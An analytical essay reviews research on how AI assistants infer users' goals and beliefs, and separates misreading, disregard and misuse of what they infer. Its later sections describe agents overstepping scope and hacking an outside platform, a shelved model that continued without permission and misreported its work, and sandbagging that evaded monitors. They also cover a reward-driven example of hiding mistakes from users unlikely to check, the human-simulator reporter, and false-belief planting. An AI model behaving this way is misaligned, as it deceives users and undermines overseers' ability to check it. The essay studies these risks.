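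The model watches a sequence of actions and proposes several hypotheses about the person's mind, each with a probability *q*. For each hypothesis, a planning program or another language model estimates *L*, the probability that someone with that mental state would have acted this way, and *P*, how plausible the mental state was to begin with. The reward is

*R* = *q*₁ log(*L*₁*P*₁) + … + *q*_N log(*L*_N*P*_N) − (*q*₁ log *q*₁ + … + *q*_N log *q*_N)

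Suppose a person takes a plate out of a cabinet. This has a probability of 0.6 if they are setting the table and 0.2 if they are loading the dishwasher, and the two goals were equally plausible beforehand. The reward is then highest if the model assigns 75% to setting the table and 25% to loading the dishwasher, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. Without the part in brackets, the model would do best to assign 100% to setting the table, and the helper would commit to that goal after seeing a single plate.

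In a simulated apartment, a separate planner used these hypotheses to decide which objects to fetch. Zhang and colleagues measured the *speedup*, the time the person needs alone divided by the time needed with help, minus 1. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the speedup from 2.3% to 19.1%, which means the task took about 84% of the time the person needs alone. The speedup with Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable general model, was slightly lower, at 17.7%.

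When the model proposed only one hypothesis instead of several, the speedup fell to 10.3%, and without the bracketed part of the reward it fell to 5.2%. In a trial with 12 people doing four tasks, the trained model gave a speedup of 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the untrained model. The untrained model slowed people down on two of the tasks.

Since the trained and untrained models in the apartment used the same planner, this is good evidence that better inference about a person's goal produces better help. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the paper lists one apartment for both training and testing. Speedups were even larger in a simpler grid world, but there only the trained model received a hint about which object the person would pick up first.

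But the comparison doesn't show whether the inference is necessary, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a helper to act well without stating any hypotheses. The helper in the apartment also inferred only goals, though the model answered questions about beliefs in a separate test. An assistant that infers only goals might work out that Maria wants to send a contract but not that she is wrong about where it is.

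### With and without an explicit model

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) compared the two approaches in a version of Minecraft. A simulated human builds a house that the assistant has never seen, and the assistant has to work out the design from the human's actions. One kind of assistant learned directly from reward which actions to take. The other, AssistanceZero, also learned to predict what the human would do and which actions would earn a reward, and used these predictions to plan.

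The direct learners built at most 7.2% of the house, even after careful tuning, while AssistanceZero built 27.0%. The simulated human needed about 200 actions alone, at least 191 with a direct learner and 158 with AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues believe the direct learners failed because they had to learn to predict the goal while also learning to act on it, and the reward was very noisy. Most of what they built early in training was wrong, so they learned to build almost nothing.

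When the researchers switched off AssistanceZero's planning after training, it did just as well, building 27.3% of the house. So the explicit predictions helped it learn a good policy, but it no longer needed to plan with them when it acted. This supports the earlier argument that training may fail to find behavior that a model-free system could in principle produce. But the planning during training may have helped as much as the predictions about the human. The comparison also doesn't depend on false beliefs.

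*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) studies false beliefs. Simulated pedestrians each walk to one of 24 places, such as cafés and gyms. All the places are open, but some pedestrians wrongly believe that certain ones are closed. A network has to predict a pedestrian's destination from their earlier trips and part of the current route.

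Doering and colleagues compared three networks. The first was trained end to end to predict a pedestrian's destination from the route. The second was also trained to estimate the pedestrian's beliefs and preferences, but its prediction didn't have to rely on those estimates. The third had to base its prediction on its own estimates of those beliefs and preferences, together with the current route. All three were tested on combinations of supposed closures that had not appeared in training. After half the route, the first network was right 26.3% of the time, the second 28.5%, and the third 34.4%. After the whole route, the figures were 41.3%, 43.6% and 51.9%.

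This is very close to the model view's prediction, but the gain may not come from beliefs. When Doering and colleagues removed the beliefs from the third network and left the preferences, it did about as well on ordinary test routes. They don't report the same comparison for the new combinations of closures, where beliefs should matter most. Telling the full network that a pedestrian thought the destination was closed lowered the predicted probability of that destination by only one or two percentage points. In further training runs, the network that didn't have to use its estimates did better on ordinary routes (25.3% against 19.6%). The explicit structure may well have helped, but perhaps mainly through preferences.

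### Help and understanding can come apart

If following intent depended on a general ability to reason about minds, training that improved one should usually improve the other. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *Mind2Dialogue*. They simulated users with changing beliefs, goals and moods, and had an "oracle" assistant with full access to those states reply to them. They then trained ordinary models to imitate the oracle's replies from the conversation alone, and to answer questions about the simulated users.

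Three models improved by 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points at respecting preferences that users had expressed earlier in a conversation. Two of them also got better at predicting characters' beliefs and actions in BigToM, a separate set of stories, but the third, OLMo, got worse at both, by 8.2 and 7.0 points.

When Llama trained on only one kind of example, it improved mainly at the ability it practiced. Training on the questions alone raised its average score on theory-of-mind tests from 40.5% to 52.3%, but its replies followed users' preferences slightly less often, 22.7% of the time instead of 24.5%. Training on the replies alone made them follow users' preferences 66.0% of the time, but raised the theory-of-mind score less, to 46.3%. As in the repeated games, a prompt can sometimes narrow this gap between inferring and acting. In *BASIS* (2026), a test of assistants, models usually solved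 users' problems better when they had to infer the user's mental state first.

OLMo got better at helping users but worse at reasoning about characters' beliefs, which fits the behavior view. But a model can remember that a user dislikes spicy food and recommend a restaurant accordingly without having to notice that the user is mistaken about anything. A shortcut such as "repeat back what the user said they like" could produce much of the gain, but it wouldn't help when Maria wrongly believes a contract is still where she left it.

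## Assistants with real users: misunderstanding, disregard and misuse of what is inferred

Suppose Maria's client calls to say the contract is unsigned. Her assistant may have *misread* her, inferring that she wanted whatever was in Drafts. It may have worked out which file she wanted but *disregarded* this, perhaps because the file in Drafts was quicker to send. Or it may have *misused* information about her, for example by skipping the search for the right file because she never opens attachments. Maria sees the same result each time, but a better model of her mind would help with misreading, wouldn't by itself prevent disregard, and could make misuse easier.

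Experiments can help tell misunderstanding, disregard and misuse apart. If the assistant succeeds once it is told what Maria wants, it had probably misread her. If it still sends the wrong file, disregard is more likely. A failure that depends on what she can notice suggests misuse. None of these signs is conclusive. The small models in Kwon's experiments, for instance, already represented what people wanted, yet they did better when told how to act on it. Reports about assistants in use seldom include such experiments, so many real failures are hard to classify.

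### Too much cooking

Misreading is easiest to establish when users can say what the assistant got wrong. Zhao and colleagues built a system that infers people's motives from recordings of their screens, and participants described several of its mistakes. It concluded that there was a problematic conflict between one man's research and his cooking with friends. He agreed that there was a tension but not that anything was wrong, although the conclusion made him wonder, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" The system had the facts right but misjudged how he valued them, which is the inversion problem again. Another participant said that some conclusions were true of her only during spring break, when the system had observed her.

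Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 also mistook some users writing in English for Russian speakers. This case is unusually clear because Anthropic's researchers could examine the model's internals.

An assistant can also understand someone and still do the work badly. When Zhao and colleagues had an agent carry out a sample of proposals, it completed 72% of them, and participants rated the quality slightly below neutral on average. In one case it filled a grant application with outdated or ill-fitting information from the participant's files. This looks like incompetence, another explanation to rule out before concluding that an assistant misunderstood the user's intent.

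The same system raises the question of which of a person's aims an assistant should serve. Its proposals met participants' underlying needs better than proposals based only on the task, but the two could differ greatly. For a student writing a report on AI and social media, the task-based proposal was an outline. The system had inferred that she turned to social media when her work felt uncertain, so it proposed dividing the work into small steps with scheduled breaks.

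She might welcome that. But if she had asked for an outline and received a schedule, the assistant would have put its own view of what was good for her ahead of what she was trying to do. Zhao and colleagues warn about this kind of paternalism and suggest letting users edit what the system proposes.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The more serious recent cases involve agents that can act on other computers. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Seetharaman reported that OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks. The agents' task evidently didn't include attacking another company, but Seetharaman doesn't say whether they misunderstood the task's limits or ignored them.

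Drawing on this incident, OpenAI later built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did so in the test. OpenAI presents this as one test of Astra's improved understanding of user intent.

However, the test measures what a model does, which could improve without any change in what it understands. Sol may have known that a target was off limits. Disregard is a plausible explanation when a task can't be completed within the rules, but the same pressure could lead a model to interpret vague rules too loosely. Asking Sol beforehand whether each target was within its scope would have helped to distinguish disregard from misunderstanding.

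OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. The number of flags is a useful measure of how often things go wrong, but it doesn't separate the causes either.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, followed by Reuters and other outlets, including CNA in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

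The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) gives more detail from the Journal's report. The model had trouble with "scope authorization", continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had or hadn't done.

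Continuing without permission could be misreading, if the model took the user to want the job finished at any cost, or disregard, if it represented the user's wish to be consulted and went ahead anyway. The inaccurate reports could be misuse, if the model told users what they hoped to hear, or simply mistakes about its own actions. The news accounts don't report which, and these were internal tests of a model the public never used. The accounts do show that a developer found problems with following intent serious enough to cancel a release.

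Using an inference for something other than what the user wants isn't always misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which only the conversation as a whole reveals that a user may be planning harm. The model is supposed to recognize this and respond safely, even if the user wants something else. It also applies stricter rules to people it predicts are under 18. Holmov and colleagues likewise found that refusals can follow a model's estimate of the user's intent. In these cases, the assistant uses its reading of one person on behalf of others, including the company that deploys it. Whether that is misuse depends on whether they have the authority to ask for it.

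### Better scores on stories, little change in conversation

If assistants failed people mainly by misreading them, improving their theory of mind should make them more useful. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested four methods that raise scores on existing story tests. One prompt, Foresee and Reflect, has the model predict how a situation will develop and reflect on that, and a second prompt has it take the other person's perspective. The other two methods train the model, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning.

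The researchers adapted these methods from stories to conversations, for example by replacing the main character's name with "I" in the training data. They applied the methods to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, but couldn't train GPT-4o by reinforcement learning. The models then helped simulated users with questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and responded to people seeking mental health counseling. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly and the average counseling score.

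| Method | GPT-4o, questions | Llama, questions | GPT-4o, counseling | Llama, counseling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 71.4% | 7.37 | 7.37 |
| Foresee and Reflect | 83.4% | 71.0% | 7.58 | 7.39 |
| Perspective-taking | 82.6% | 69.9% | 7.58 | 7.49 |
| Imitation | 83.3% | 69.6% | 7.40 | 7.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | not tested | 70.8% | not tested | 7.38 |

No method significantly helped with answering these questions, writing code or editing documents. The only significant change on the questions was a fall of 6.55 percentage points in Llama's physics score after imitation training. That fall may mean little, because about two of the test's 42 comparisons would reach the usual threshold by chance.

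Results were better in counseling, where both prompts gave GPT-4o a small but significant improvement, mostly by making its replies more attentive and empathetic. But the two training methods, which used stories about minds, significantly lowered Llama's scores for ethics, by up to 0.40 points on a second set of emotional support conversations.

Gong and colleagues also had 100 people talk to the models about problems such as a job crisis or academic pressure. Over three rounds, each person ranked anonymous replies from different versions of a model. Among the four versions of GPT-4o, the one with the Foresee and Reflect prompt came first 29.1% of the time and the unmodified one 21.9%, when chance would give 25%. The differences weren't significant. Participants' rankings barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete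 agreement). People may have been unable to tell the versions apart, or may have wanted different things from them.

This damages the model view less than it first appears to. One of the two training methods comes from the paper that introduced ExploreToM, and the other from Lu and colleagues, who trained on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. Both datasets failed Zhong and colleagues' audit for shortcuts, so the trained models may have learned little about minds. Many of the tasks may also have required little theory of mind. Someone who asks a physics question usually wants the right answer, and an assistant that doesn't know physics can't help by understanding them better. Gong and colleagues themselves suggest that the models may already understand users well enough for most tasks.

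The study also used real people only for the emotional conversations, so it can't show how the methods would affect people who want help with work. But it gives developers a reason not to treat a higher score on story tests as evidence that an assistant will serve its users better.

### Learning who will check

Misuse differs from misreading in that a better model of the user can increase it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer trains an assistant to get the highest possible ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The assistant has made a mistake. If it admits this, the user gives it a 2. If it hides the mistake, the user gives it a 5 without noticing anything, or a 1 after checking and finding out. When the probability of checking is *c*, hiding the mistake earns on average:

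5(1 − *c*) + 1 × *c* = 5 − 4*c*

This is more than 2 whenever *c* is below 75%. If 80% of users check and the assistant can't tell which ones, hiding mistakes gets an average rating of only 1.8, so it does best to admit every mistake. If it learns to recognize exactly who checks, it will still be honest with those users but will start hiding its mistakes from the other 20%. This better understanding of its users raises its average rating for jobs with a mistake from 2 to 2.6.

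The false reports by GPT-6.1 Astra might have had a similar origin. To find out, we would need to know whether they were more common when users couldn't check them, and the news accounts don't include that information.

### When the model of the mind is the shortcut

Hiding a mistake brings more reward in the example because the developer rewards approval. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a related problem in which people reward only answers they are confident are correct. In their main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault, and people watch the diamond through a camera. The system has learned to predict what the camera will show. To do this well, it presumably represents what is happening in the vault, including things the camera misses.

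To find out what information the system has, the developers train an added component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They take the training answers from cases where people can tell. The reporter could get these answers right in two very different ways. A *direct translator* puts what the system represents about the diamond into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

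As long as the people who supply the answers are right, both reporters have zero training error. Their answers differ if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there, because that is what a person looking at the screen would think.

Here the shortcut relies on modeling someone's beliefs, whereas in the earlier examples it let a system avoid doing so. A system that knew nothing about people couldn't take this shortcut. Maria might ask her assistant whether the client received the signed contract. An assistant that answers as a human simulator would tell her yes based on what she can see, perhaps a sent email with an attachment called "contract".

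The obvious remedies don't reliably work. If better-informed people supply the training answers, the reporter could simulate those people instead. Developers could favor simpler reporters, but the human simulator might be the simpler one. If the system represents the vault very differently from human concepts, translating its representation into words could be complicated, whereas the system may already contain a good model of people that the reporter can reuse.

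The example is also a problem for the behavior view. Its supporters can reply that a good enough test would show the two reporters behaving differently, but such a test requires testers who know more than the camera shows them. If the testers staged a theft, a reporter that modeled ordinary viewers would fail. A reporter that modeled the testers, who know about the staged theft, would pass and might still be wrong about thefts that nobody staged.

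Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected a method if they could describe a plausible way for it to fail. Their argument therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator, but how likely ordinary training is to do so remains an empirical question.

### Tests that a system can anticipate

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that modeling people also weakens the evidence from testing. They imagine asking a very capable AI system to design a city's public transport. Its designers first test it on invented cities, and its plans look sensible and come with convincing arguments. If the system has no model of people, the most likely reason its plans look good is that they are good. If it does model people, its plans may look good partly because it has learned what people approve of, so human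 approval is no longer an independent check.

That affects how to interpret Astra's perfect score for staying within its authorized scope. Astra may have recognized what the testers were looking for, which would make the score weaker evidence of its reliability elsewhere than if it respects such limits generally. OpenAI warns in an update to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It advises reading the results alongside its findings about *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is in a test.

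The system card also has terms for this behavior in a model's written reasoning. *Metagaming* is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It becomes *oversight gaming* if the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. Oversight gaming is close to misuse as defined here, with the developer as the principal whose expectations the model exploits.

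When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. It was also better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning. These results show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI reports that it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the results make it harder to rely on what Astra writes when deciding whether it misunderstood a user, or disregarded or misused what it inferred.

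Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. This concern seems remote for an assistant that tracks what Maria knows about two folders, but it would matter if systems came to simulate people in great detail.

### Arranging what people believe

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) lists areas where a language model's theory of mind could affect people. For individuals, these include working out a user's goals, adapting to the user in conversation, showing empathy, and users' tendency to treat the model as a person. For groups, they include reconciling people's values, cooperation and competition, and moral judgment. Street finds opportunities and risks in each area. For example, an assistant that can tell when a user is confused can explain things better, but it can also tell when the user is unlikely to object.

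Most research on this subject concerns persuasion through conversation, but an assistant with access to files and calendars can also influence beliefs by changing what people see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by reversing the Sally-Anne task, in which a model predicts what a character will believe. Here the model had to bring about a belief by moving objects and sending characters from room to room.

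If the goal is for Liam to believe Ava is in the break room when she is in the lobby, the model could have Liam watch her enter the break room, send him away and then move her to the lobby. Other goals concerned beliefs about beliefs, or combined up to three such aims. Each model attempted 600 tasks, of which 440 required at least one false belief. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models ordinary questions about stories in which the same beliefs arose. The table shows results for the false-belief tasks.

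| Model | Answered all the questions | Brought about all the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | less than 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Gemini did better than GPT-5 on the questions but less than half as well at bringing about beliefs, so the questions were a poor guide to what a model could do. GPT-5 failed the questions for 102 tasks but succeeded at 74 of those tasks. Forty people attempted the same tasks using a click-and-drag display. Their success rate was between those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and didn't differ significantly from Sonnet's.

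Slater and colleagues found that GPT-5's performance varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a hotel, than people's did. The evidence is weak for the false-belief tasks, because each setting had only 88 of them and chance alone could produce about as much variation as GPT-5 showed.

Models and people both did better when the goal was to produce a true belief. Sonnet's odds of success were about six times as high for true beliefs as for false ones, so if it succeeded at 80% of the true-belief tasks, it would be expected to succeed at about 39% of the false-belief tasks. Slater and colleagues see this as a good sign for alignment, but it is a modest one, because producing a false belief also requires hiding something, which makes the task harder for models and people alike. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model, so it may shrink further as models improve.

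The experiment shows that some models can plan around what another person will see. Maria's assistant could use that ability to put a note about the swap where she is sure to find it, or to rename the file it wrongly sent so that nothing in her folders revealed the mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would deceive anyone unprompted, because the researchers told the model which beliefs to bring about, the characters did as they were told, and nobody had a reason to want the result.

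### Knowing an intent and serving it

One response to these dangers is to build assistants that don't model people. Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on such systems, but they don't propose avoiding human models entirely, and they acknowledge that doing so would be hard. The experiments on language models' activations suggest that a system that learns from what people write or approve of may form a model of them even if nobody designs one. Some tasks, such as designing a better battery, may need very little knowledge of people, but following an instruction like Maria's needs more, because what she wants depends on what she knows. An assistant that couldn't infer what she knows would be safe from one kind of misuse, but it would send her client the wrong contract.

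It makes more sense to separate what an assistant infers from what it does with the inference. Write *P*(*m*) for the probability it gives to each possible state of Maria's mind, and *V*(*a*, *m*) for how highly it values taking action *a* if she is in that state. It then picks the action with the highest total:

*P*(*m*₁)*V*(*a*, *m*₁) + *P*(*m*₂)*V*(*a*, *m*₂) + …

Misreading is an error in *P*. Misuse comes from the wrong *V*, such as one that values good ratings most. A more accurate *P* helps Maria if *V* measures whether she gets the file she wants, but if *V* measures her rating, it makes the assistant better at getting good ratings whether or not she gets the right file. Disregard fits the formula less neatly, because the assistant may value something else more, such as finishing quickly, or may never use its estimate of *P* when it chooses.

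Real systems needn't keep *P* and *V* in separate places, but the distinction helps with design. An assistant that sends contracts needs to know what Maria has seen, but it doesn't need a general account of her personality. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the system connected one participant's habits of checking Instagram likes, competitive coding rankings and his peers' salaries, and inferred that he often judged himself by comparison with others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a social media feed could use such an inference to show a person fewer posts that brag about achievements. An advertiser could use it to sell him something by making him feel left behind. Because the inference would be equally accurate in both cases, they stress consent and control over what such a system collects.

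Researchers could test for this distinction by having an assistant make the same mistake for Maria, who opens every attachment, and for Tom, who never does. An assistant that serves its users should tell them both. If it tells only Maria, it has modeled both users well, and a more accurate model would only help it choose whom to deceive.
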